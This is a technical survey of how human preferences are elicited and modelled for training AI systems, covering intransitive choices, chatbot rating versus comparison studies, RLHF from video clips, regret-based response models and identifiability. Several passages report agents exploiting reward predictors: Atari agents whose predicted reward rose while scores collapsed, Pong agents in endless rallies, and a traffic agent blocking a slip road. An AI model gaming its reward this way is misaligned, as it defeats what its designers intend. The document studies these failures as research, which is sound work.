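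Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern, so the study doesn't measure how common it is. Each then judged all ten pairs 20 times over five weeks. Six students' majority choices were intransitive, and for five of them his test rejected transitivity at the 5% level. Subject 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

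The Bradley–Terry model would describe this student badly, making someone with firm and predictable answers look almost indifferent. Each gamble took part in 80 comparisons, of which a won 41, b 43, c 37, d 39 and e 40. The fit depends only on these totals, so the model would give all five gambles nearly the same score and predict that, in every pair, each gamble would be chosen between 44% and 56% of the time.

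The rule behind the circle is quite sensible. Tversky describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two candidates' scores differ by three points or less, the employer ignores the difference and hires the more experienced one. In the kidney interviews, the participant who thought a two-year difference in waiting time too small to matter was using a similar threshold. The two-stage model of Cousins and colleagues cannot represent such a threshold, because the model allows jumps in the value of an attribute but not in the difference between two patients.

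In a second study, Tversky had 15 students, again selected from a larger group, choose between college applicants. About 31% of the triples of applicants were intransitive, compared with the 20% he expected from people with transitive preferences who sometimes make mistakes. None of the students had noticed that their choices were intransitive. One said he must have made a mistake, but found the threshold rule reasonable when Tversky explained it.

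Psychologists still dispute the evidence. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity is lacking. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) trace the controversy to Tversky's statistical analysis. One difficulty is that a person who switches between several transitive orders can produce a circle of majorities. Any one transitive order can agree with at most four of Subject 1's five majority choices, so under such switching the five percentages could not add up to more than 400. They add up to 410, but chance could easily produce that excess with 20 answers per pair. A person who switches between orders, like one with intransitive preferences, doesn't have a single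 fixed score for each gamble.

### Rating and comparing chatbot answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers agree. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the same answers in 500 pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers combined three workers' judgements on each item, then checked whether the higher-rated answer had also won the comparison.

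| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

According to the abstract, the two formats disagree 60% of the time, but in most of these cases one format produced a tie and the other a winner. They produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

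Different people answered in each format, which may explain much of this disagreement. Bansal and colleagues also compared a fourth worker's choices with the consensus of three others, counting half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time, so the formats disagreed about as much as one worker disagrees with others doing the same task. Two verdicts that each combine three workers' answers should agree somewhat more often than that, so format may still have a real effect, but the 60% figure exaggerates it.

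A further test supports this interpretation. Workers saw two answers side by side and rated both from 1 to 7. These ratings disagreed with the separate ones in 58% of pairs, although both formats asked for numbers. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. Their examples don't establish which qualities, because according to the abstract raters favoured denser answers, but in the worked example the raters penalised density and those who compared the answers liked it.

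The researchers then tested whether the feedback format affects which chatbot looks best. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small chatbot. When people compared the chatbot's answers with those of a reference model, its win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the ratings-based picks and to 45.1% with the comparison-based ones. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 5.0 points for the ratings-based picks and 4.3 for the comparison-based ones, a difference too small to be meaningful with 553 test questions. A developer who tested only with comparisons would therefore have found a clear advantage for the comparison-based picks that didn't appear in the ratings.

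### Combining the two formats

Many developers already use something between a choice and a number. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common technique is a scale on which annotators mark which answer they prefer and by how much. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports a study in which annotators also stated how much they would pay for the better answer. This took roughly 6–10% longer, and a model trained on the amounts had 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. The error was presumably measured against the stated amounts, which would favour the model trained on them. The gambling experiments also make it hard to accept that a price is the true preference and a choice only approximates it.

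*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with comparisons. A rating of one item normally gives no information about the others, but if people have also compared the items, that rating can change the estimates for all of them. This works only if both kinds of answer reflect the same underlying values, and preference reversals cast doubt on that.

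There is less evidence on comparing whole groups of behaviours. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts spent 21 minutes with each of two tools, one for comparing pairs of behaviours and one for comparing whole groups. The groupwise tool produced the better agent in seven of ten sessions, but if the tools were equally effective, it would do at least that well by chance 17% of the time. The experts also found pairwise comparison easier.

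### Measured with error or made up on the spot

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether a simple model of stable preferences, reported imperfectly, could explain these results. In the model, each student truly prefers one bet and makes random errors in both tasks, with a separate error rate for each. If $p$ is the chance that a student truly prefers the safe bet, the model fits the first experiment only if $p(1-p)$ is 0.295, which is impossible because the product cannot exceed 0.25. At $p = 0.5$, where the model comes closest, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but they occurred in 42.5% and 3.1% of cases.

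That rules out errors equally likely in both directions. Someone might still have a stable preference but habitually overprice large prizes, and a designer could then estimate that bias and subtract it. The nine students who changed their answers seem to have thought at least one of their original answers was a mistake. But the experimenter had become more and more insistent, so they may have been forming a new preference to satisfy him.

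The other reading, which Slovic set out in 1995, is that people construct the preference while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this to chatbot annotators, especially on questions that are ambiguous or involve values. If an annotator chooses answer A in 75% of contexts, the fitted scores are the same on either reading. The designer can ignore the remaining 25% if it is error. But if it reflects considerations that matter in some contexts, the 75% figure will change when the contexts do.

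### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the assumptions that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should be aligned with the preferences of one or more people. It argues that a system should instead meet normative standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards.

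*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises the argument that an annotator's comparison is better understood as a judgement of how good an answer is of its kind, in a particular context, than as a report of what the user wants. On this view, if some raters penalise dense answers and others reward them, the remedy is to decide how dense an assistant's answers ought to be, which counting more votes would not settle.

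The best reply is that constructed preferences can still be informative. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* accepts that a 75% share can be a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible when the variation comes from legitimate considerations that matter more in some contexts than in others. The designer would then keep preferences as the target but measure them across many contexts. This seems right if those contexts resemble the ones in which people will use the system. It helps less with the two bets, because people favoured the safe bet 51% of the time when choosing between them and 12% of the time when pricing them, and any average depends on how much weight the designer gives each format.

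Defenders of preferences can also point out that the people negotiating the proposed standards would have to choose between drafts or rate them, and their answers could depend on the format too. The kidney surveys asked who should receive the organ, which is close to a normative judgement, and participants still contradicted themselves. Negotiation does have an advantage over a survey, because people must give reasons to others who can challenge them.

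## Comparing video clips to train game players and simulated robots

In the kidney and gambling studies, researchers fitted an objective only after people had finished answering. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained agents while people were still answering, and drew new questions from what the agents had learned to do so far. The agents played Atari games or controlled simple simulated robots. Researchers have since changed most of the components, but the basic loop is still used, including to train chatbots.

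### The training loop

At first, the agent acts more or less at random. A program cuts the agent's behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, or presses "tie" or "can't tell". The program then fits a neural network, called the reward predictor, to all the answers so far. The predictor assigns a reward to each moment of behaviour, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to collect as much predicted reward as possible. The person then compares clips of the improved agent, and the cycle repeats throughout training.

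The predictor makes this feasible, because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the predictor supplied the rewards for everything else.

The response model is Bradley–Terry, with one addition: the score of a clip is the sum of the rewards of its moments. If $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ is the predicted reward for seeing $o_t$ and doing $a_t$ at moment $t$, then

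$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}, \qquad R_A = \sum_{t \in A} \hat r(o_t, a_t).$$

Suppose each clip has four moments. In clip A, a robot takes a step forward, and the predicted rewards are 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, which add to 2.0. In clip B, it stumbles, and the rewards are 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4, which add to zero. The model predicts that the person will choose A with probability 7.39/8.39, or 88%. If they do, training raises the predicted reward for every moment in A and lowers it for every moment in B, even the promising one before the stumble. A single answer does not show which moment mattered, so the predictor can learn that only from other clips, where similar moments occur in different combinations.

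The method assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards, which later experiments have questioned. It also leaves the reward's baseline undetermined, because both clips are equally long and adding the same constant to every moment's reward would not change any prediction. That constant could still change what the agent does if an episode can end early, since a positive one would reward survival and a negative one would reward ending the episode quickly. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings for a different reason, which was that a simulation that stops when the robot falls over reveals information about the task. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen.

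### Allowing for slips and ties

Under the plain formula, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the difference between the clips grows. But people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. The predicted probability becomes $0.9\,P(A \succ B) + 0.05$, which is 84% in the example. The adjustment matters most when the clips differ greatly. If they differ by 10 points, the plain formula gives the wrong answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip would distort the fit. The adjusted formula raises that probability to about 1 in 20, so a slip has almost no effect.

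If people answer at random 10% of the time, they get 5% of obvious pairs wrong. That is high compared with the roughly 1% that Boerstler and colleagues found on easy pairs of patients, but people judged the clips in only three to five seconds.

The instructions told people to choose "tie" when the clips looked about the same and "can't tell" when they were confusing or hard to evaluate. The program recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two totals together, and discarded pairs marked "can't tell". The coin flip in the kidney study had combined these two kinds of indecision. As in that study, however, half-votes can hide a small preference.

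Christiano and colleagues also trained three predictors, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averaged their rewards. Where the three disagree about a pair of clips, the answers collected so far are presumably not enough to show which clip people would prefer. The program therefore used a simple form of active elicitation, drawing ten times as many pairs as it needed and showing people those on which the predictions varied most.

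### What people managed to teach

The researchers compared human answers with simulated answers from a program that always chose the clip with more of the task's built-in reward. The agent never saw this reward. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human work.

On eight simulated-robot tasks, agents trained on 700 answers did nearly as well as agents trained directly on the built-in reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, and were clearly better on one task, Ant, which uses a four-legged robot. The instructions for Ant told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped the agent more than the small bonus for standing in the built-in reward.

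The Atari games were harder, and people answered 5,500 questions on each. In most of the seven games, human answers worked as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and the results were often similar to those from 40% fewer simulated answers. The researchers suggest that human answers were sometimes less useful because people made mistakes, contractors working on the same game judged differently, and answers arrived in bursts, so too many covered the same stretch of training. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human teachers, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent beat one trained on the score.

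These comparisons are rough. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the simulated results average three or five. An author supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks.

The contractors also judged clips by written rules rather than by their own preferences, and for most robot tasks those rules amounted to the built-in reward in words. The experiments therefore tested whether people could pass on an objective that the researchers already had. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was movement to the right, and height decided if two clips were "roughly tied" on that. Tversky used this kind of threshold rule to explain circular choices. Someone who followed it exactly could give three answers that no reward function fits, preferring a high, slow clip to one of middling height and speed, the middling clip to a low, fast one, and the low, fast clip to the high,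 slow one.

The method is meant mainly for tasks without a built-in reward, and the best-known example is a backflip. The researchers taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it, using 900 answers and less than an hour of human time. They also taught another robot to run on one leg with 800 answers, and an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars with about 1,300. For these tasks, they judged the clips themselves. Because a backflip has no score, the evidence of success is a set of videos.

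### When the questions stop too early

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time. They used simulated answers for these tests, so human error can't explain the failures.

When people gave all their answers at the start of training, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The predictor had learned only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part. A likely explanation is that an untrained agent loses many points and wins few, so the early clips include few examples of scoring.

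In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons. They then froze the reward predictor from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. No game improved significantly, although the predictor had already learned from thousands of answers, which should have made training easier than the first time. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. Its predicted reward kept rising while its actual score collapsed, because it had found behaviour to which the predictor wrongly gave high reward.

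People can mark such behaviour as bad when it appears in the clips, provided they are still answering questions. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen predictors, although scores sometimes dipped temporarily during ordinary training. This is good evidence for asking questions throughout training. However, the agent has to misbehave before anyone can correct it, which is harmless in a game but may not be elsewhere. People also have to recognise the problem from a clip of about 1.7 seconds.

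A kidney exchange with eight patient profiles is much less vulnerable to this problem, because participants compared every pair of profiles. A game has far more situations than anyone could judge, and training pushes the agent towards those the predictor overvalues.

Choosing questions by how much the predictors disagreed proved less useful. In the 2017 experiments, it led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement from it and went back to random choice, which was also faster. Perhaps the predictors disagreed most about strange clips that hardly mattered to a competent agent.

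The robot tasks also supported asking for comparisons. Predictors fitted to comparisons worked much better there than predictors fitted to each clip's exact total reward, probably because the totals varied so widely. On Atari, where the researchers reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of predictor was consistently better.

### Writing a reward by hand, then correcting it

Learning a reward from scratch takes many answers from people, and designers often know roughly what they want. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a hand-written reward $r_0$ and learns only a correction $g$, so the agent trains on $r_0 + g$.

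One of their tasks is to control a fleet of self-driving cars so that motorway traffic flows well. The hand-written reward is average speed. An agent trained on it blocks the slip road, because the cars already on the motorway go faster if nobody can join. The method collects preferences between this agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy, which here imitates a few human drivers. It uses these preferences to update $g$, trains the agent again and repeats the comparison.

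Suppose the hand-written reward gives the blocked road 10 points and ordinary driving 6, but the person prefers ordinary driving. To agree with the person, the correction has to shift the difference by more than 4 points. It could add points to ordinary driving or subtract them from blocking the road, and the usual loss treats the two alike because it depends only on the difference. But adding points would encourage the agent to copy the reference drivers, mediocre habits included. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore minimise

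$$L(g) = L_{\text{pref}}(r_0 + g) + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{right}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{wrong}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big].$$

Here $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual comparison loss and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction for a run $\tau$. The middle term averages over pairs that the hand-written reward ranks correctly, and discourages any correction to them. The last term averages over pairs that it ranks wrongly, and discourages changes to the preferred run, so most of the correction applies to the other run. This suits rewards that score bad behaviour too highly, which the researchers think is the usual mistake. In case it isn't, they reduce $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ during training.

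They tested the method on traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and a toy task about watering tomatoes. With the number of comparisons they allowed, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. When they removed the two extra terms, training became less stable and the repaired reward overvalued the reference policy's mediocre actions, as the traffic example would suggest. In the insulin task, though, performance eventually deteriorated when they trained an agent on the repaired reward for longer.

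A program simulated all of the answers by drawing them from the Bradley–Terry model, using the true reward. Each comparison covered two entire runs, and a run in the insulin task has 5,760 steps, so real doctors would probably need a summary of each run. Their answers might depend on what the summary included.

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to robot arms. The hand-written reward can be as crude as the distance between the hand and the object. When simulated teachers gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, an arm trained with the corrected reward succeeded at pressing a button 99% of the time, compared with 16% for a method without a hand-written reward. When 15% of the answers were wrong, the rates fell to 46% and 2%. The correction also worked when the researchers reversed the sign of the hand-written reward, because the network received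 that reward's value as an input and could learn to reverse it.

Cao and colleagues tested one task on people. Five volunteers answered 400 questions about opening a window, and the robot learned faster than with the older method. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward as a "soft reference". Volunteers who were unsure could pick the higher number, so the result is weak evidence of how well people would do without seeing the rewards.

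### Simulated people

Simulated answers take little effort to produce and make experiments repeatable, and much of the field relies on them. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their method on people other than the authors, and only 41% of those included non-experts, so at most about one in five of all the studies did. Muslimani and Taylor tested their own method on 16 people and found that it still outperformed an older one. They describe the group as diverse, but 12 of the 16 had a background in AI or machine learning.

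Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They asked 50 people to judge each pair of clips of a simulated walking robot and used the most popular answer. In the table, a score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the built-in reward for the same length of time.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
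|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round, human answers | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After the first round, simulated answers | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| After the last round, human answers | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round, simulated answers | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

People were better teachers at the beginning, when the robot was flailing, and worse at the end, when both clips showed nearly the right behaviour. Individual mistakes are an unlikely cause, because a vote among 50 people cancels most of them out, and training only on pairs with high agreement made no meaningful difference. Metcalf and colleagues think people find it hard to tell good attempts apart, but they still consider simulated answers good enough for developing methods.

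The scoring also favours the simulated teacher, because it knows the built-in reward exactly. When Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Montezuma's Revenge, those trained on human answers did much worse than those trained on simulated ones. The person judging the clips had treated the character's death as bad, but the game doesn't deduct points for it. An agent that learned to stay alive would have followed its teacher and still scored lower. The human teacher did cause other failures. People favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the agent got stuck repeating those moves.

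More recent results are mixed. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with simulated answers and 75.5 with human ones across seven robot datasets. Most of that gap comes from two datasets, and on one of them the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also found only a small gap, using ratings, although people often gave different ratings to behaviours that had earned similar rewards. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the competing methods did much worse with simulated answers than with human ones, so a simulated test can also underestimate how well a method works with people.

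Researchers have tried to make the simulated teachers more fallible. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a benchmark whose teachers choose with some randomness, give more weight to recent moments and sometimes give the wrong answer. Two leading methods did well on it only when the teacher made no errors. According to *RIME* (2024), some simulated teachers also declare a tie when the totals are close, or skip a question when both clips are poor. These rules resemble two of the explanations for coin flips in the kidney study, Min-δ and Min-U.

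All of these teachers still judge a clip by adding up the built-in reward, even if they weight some moments more than others. The learning methods make nearly the same assumption, so the tests can't show what happens when people judge clips differently. *Preference Transformer* (2023) gives an example from a maze. People shown two simulated robots preferred the one heading in the right direction, but the simulated teacher ignored direction and chose the other.

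## A grid-world experiment on what people judge when they compare behaviours

People who prefer the robot heading in the right direction are judging where it can go next, and the rewards within a short clip do not reflect that. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) based a response model on this idea and tested it on people who compared clips of a delivery van.

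### Two ways to score a clip

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare clips by the sum of their rewards. Knox and colleagues call this sum, $R_A$ for clip A, the partial return, because it covers only part of the agent's run. Their alternative is regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best available behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward that an agent can still collect from position $s$. If nothing in the task depends on chance, then

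$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(\text{start of } A) - \big[R_A + V^*(\text{end of } A)\big].$$

The first term is what the agent could have earned from the start of the clip onwards. The bracket is what it did earn plus what it can still earn. A clip without a single mistake has a regret of zero, and any other clip has a positive regret. The response model keeps the logistic curve but puts regret in place of reward:

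$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big).$$

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step, gets no extra points for reaching the goal, and starts five steps away from it. In one clip the agent moves two steps away from the goal, and in the other it moves two steps towards it.

| | Two steps away | Two steps towards |
|---|---|---|
| Best total from the start | −5 | −5 |
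| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Best total from the end | −7 | −3 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

The two clips have equal partial returns, so the partial-return model predicts that people will split 50–50. The regret model predicts that $\sigma(4)$, or about 98%, will choose the clip where the agent approaches the goal. The regret model's prediction seems much closer to what people would do.

In another example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while a second car avoids a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because only the second has lost points so far. The models agree when both clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, because the $V^*$ terms then cancel. The choice of model therefore matters mainly for short clips.

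If the task does involve chance, Knox and colleagues define regret by the quality of each decision:

$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_{t \in A} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big],$$

where $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the total the agent can expect if it makes move $a_t$ and then acts as well as possible. Someone who buys an overpriced lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but still has positive regret. The researchers suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how the form puts the question.

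The regret model also assumes more about people than the older model does. To compare behaviours by regret, people have to recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is difficult in an unfamiliar task.

### Recovering the objective from unlimited answers

Suppose a person follows a response model exactly and judges every possible pair of clips of a certain length, infinitely often. Knox and colleagues call the model identifiable if every reward function that best fits these answers leads to the same optimal behaviour as the person's own reward function.

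They prove that the regret model is identifiable. The proof requires only that people choose the clip with less regret more than half the time and split evenly when the regrets are equal, so it doesn't depend on the logistic curve. Under that condition, the clips that no other clip beats are exactly those with zero regret, which contain only optimal moves. A reward function that reproduces all the answers must rank the same clips highest, so it makes the same moves optimal in every position.

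The theorem recovers the best behaviour but not the reward itself. In the example above, a reward of 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away would produce the same regrets as a reward of −1 for every step.

Partial return can fail the test even with unlimited answers. In the researchers' first counterexample, an agent either takes a safe option worth 0 or gambles, with an even chance of losing 10 points or winning a prize. If the prize is 11 points, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should decline. But someone who judges by partial return and never errs gives the same answers for both prizes, preferring winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing.

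An analyst could use people's random errors to tell a prize of 11 from a prize of 9, but would have to trust that people make them at precisely the assumed rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person would mistakenly choose the safe option over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and about once in 8,000 if it were 9. Even without making mistakes, someone who judges by regret prefers both gambling clips to the safe one when the prize is 11, and the safe one to both when it is 9.

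The second failure is the problem of the undetermined constant, which occurs even with random error and also affects the video clips. It matters when episodes can end at different times. Here, a penalty of 1 per step makes the agent go to the goal as fast as possible, while a bonus of 1 per step makes it avoid the goal forever.

The third failure concerns the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts when it comes later. The best behaviour often depends on the discount factor, but the partial return of a single-step clip does not, because the clip contains no later rewards.

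### The delivery study

To find out how people judge behaviour, the researchers used a town map of 10 by 10 cells. A van moves one cell at a time, and each move costs $1 in fuel, or $2 on brick. A coin is worth $1 and a roadblock costs $1. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and either one ends the trip. Participants learned the rules by driving the van themselves, with instructions to maximise its profit. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips and could also answer "same" or "can't tell".

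Participants were therefore applying an objective the researchers had given them. This let the researchers calculate every clip's regret, but it means the study tests how people turn a known objective into comparisons, not what they want for themselves.

The researchers recruited 143 people on Mechanical Turk. They removed 58 who scored poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 answers. For each response model, the researchers fitted only the scale of the rewards and measured the average loss on held-out answers. The last column in the table shows this loss as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to people's answers.

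| Response model | Average loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start, reward and end | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, but neither predicted them very well. This is partly because the calculation counts "same" as half a vote for each clip, so no model can score better than 0.693 on those answers. The researchers also chose many pairs on which the two models disagree. This makes the test sharper, but the gap between the models would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

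The last model in the table shows how people's judgements differed from the regret model. Relative to a weight of 1 on the reward within the clip, the fitted weights were 0.94 on the best total from the end position and −0.53 on the best total from the start. These weights would be 1 and −1 under the regret model, and both would be 0 under partial return. People thus cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about what it earned, but they corrected for a favourable starting position only about half as much as the regret model does.

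Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Fitting an allowance for random answers made no difference to any of the models here, perhaps because the researchers had already excluded careless participants.

### How well the learned rewards worked

A response model is useful to a designer only if it leads to good behaviour, so the researchers also learned a reward function under each model and calculated the best route according to that function. They called the route near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1.

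With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving, although the regret model nearly always scored slightly higher. With between about 18 and 90 answers, the regret model succeeded more often than the partial return model. It also did better in simulations on 100 random maps, where each model learned from answers that fitted it perfectly. With 30 simulated answers, the regret model reached near-optimal driving on 83 maps and the partial return model did so on 73.

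These results make partial return look better than it otherwise would, because the researchers had collected extra data to help it. In the first batch of answers, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending, so the answers could not determine the penalty for a move. With this batch alone, partial return always led to driving worse than random, while regret always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers then added pairs in which one clip ended early. The failure shows that the constant in the second counterexample causes a problem in practice, which a designer can fix by choosing different questions.

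The regret model is difficult to fit in practice because calculating regret under a candidate reward function requires knowing the best behaviour for that function. A computer would have to solve the whole task again each time the fit tries new weights. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing routes for 70 other reward functions and using the best of these as an approximation. That worked for a small map and a reward with six weights, but a suitable set of behaviours would be much harder to prepare for a robot with many joints.

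### Reading regret as reward

Most methods for learning from clips assume that people judge partial return, whether or not they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what these methods learn if people judge regret instead. The methods fit a number to each move so that the sums over clips explain people's answers. If people judge regret, the right number for each move is its regret with the sign reversed, called the optimal advantage. It is zero for the best move in each position and negative for any other. In the earlier example, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2, although the true reward for both is −1.

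An agent trained on the exact advantages as if they were rewards still learns the right behaviour. The best total from any position is now zero, and the agent can achieve it only by making a best move every time. Training may even be easier, because a mistake lowers the reward immediately instead of several steps later. Knox and colleagues think this helps explain why methods based on partial return work so well in practice, even though partial return describes people's judgements poorly.

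Errors in the learned numbers can spoil this. For example, adding 1.1 to every move's value changes no comparison between equally long clips, so values of 1.1 for a step towards the goal and −0.9 for a step away would fit the answers just as well. An agent that treats these values as rewards gains 0.2 each time it steps forward and back, so it does best by doing this forever. An agent that instead makes the move with the highest value in each position goes straight to the goal under either set of numbers. The researchers recommend this second approach, which also needs no further training. They show that the two approaches can differ only if the best move in some position has a learned value other than zero, and that the damage depends on how much reward the agent can collect by going round in a loop.

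Another drawback is that a record of which steps were mistakes becomes out of date when the task changes, for example if someone moves the goal. A penalty of 1 per step still applies after such a move.

### Separating objectives from errors

Both response models take it for granted that people tend to choose the clip that scores better by their own objective. Suppose a participant always picks the clip in which the van drives away from its destination. They may want the van to arrive and have confused the two buttons, or they may want it to stay away and have answered correctly. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone with reward $r$ who tends to pick the better clip gives exactly the same answers as someone with reward $-r$ who tends to pick the worse one:

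$$\sigma(R_A - R_B) = \sigma\big((-R_B) - (-R_A)\big).$$

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person's behaviour as the result of an objective and a planner, which is whatever procedure the person uses to turn the objective into actions. Many different combinations of the two produce the same behaviour in every situation, so observing more behaviour cannot distinguish them. Choosing the simplest combination doesn't solve the problem either, because some badly wrong combinations are about as simple as the right one. For example, the mirror image above only adds two minus signs to the right combination.

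The theorem about regret does not contradict this result, because it assumes that people choose the clip with less regret more than half the time, which rules out the mirror image. Jeon and colleagues also rule it out by assuming that the reliability parameter $\beta$ is never negative.

Such an assumption cannot come from the behaviour itself. Researchers often make one when they clean their data. Knox and colleagues treated a preference for hitting sheep as a misunderstanding or a lapse of attention, and McElfresh and colleagues did the same with people who gave a kidney to a dead patient. Both decisions seem right, but the participants' answers alone could not have justified them. It would be harder to decide whether someone who favours heavy drinkers has made a mistake.

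Designers can also assume that people make a specific kind of error, such as overpricing bets with large prizes, or they can ask people which of their answers they regard as mistakes. Designers who ask must still assume that people's second thoughts are closer to their objective than their first ones.

### People who are still learning

A person may also choose badly at first because they haven't yet learned what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many film genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. A recommendation system sees which films the person watches, but not how much they enjoy each one. The researchers ask what such an observer can infer under two assumptions about the learner.

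The first assumption is only that the learner improves, meaning that their average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. The paper also calls this shortfall regret, but here it covers everything the learner has done, not a short clip. The observer can then learn which option is best by guessing that it is whatever the learner chose last. If the learner's total shortfall after $T$ choices is at most $f(T)$, the observer's total shortfall is at most $f(T) + 1$.

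However, the observer can't learn how good the other options are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of inference, there is some learner of this kind for which the method's total error grows in proportion to $T$. This is because a person who settles on thrillers and watches nothing else would have the same viewing record whether they found comedies almost as good or detested them.

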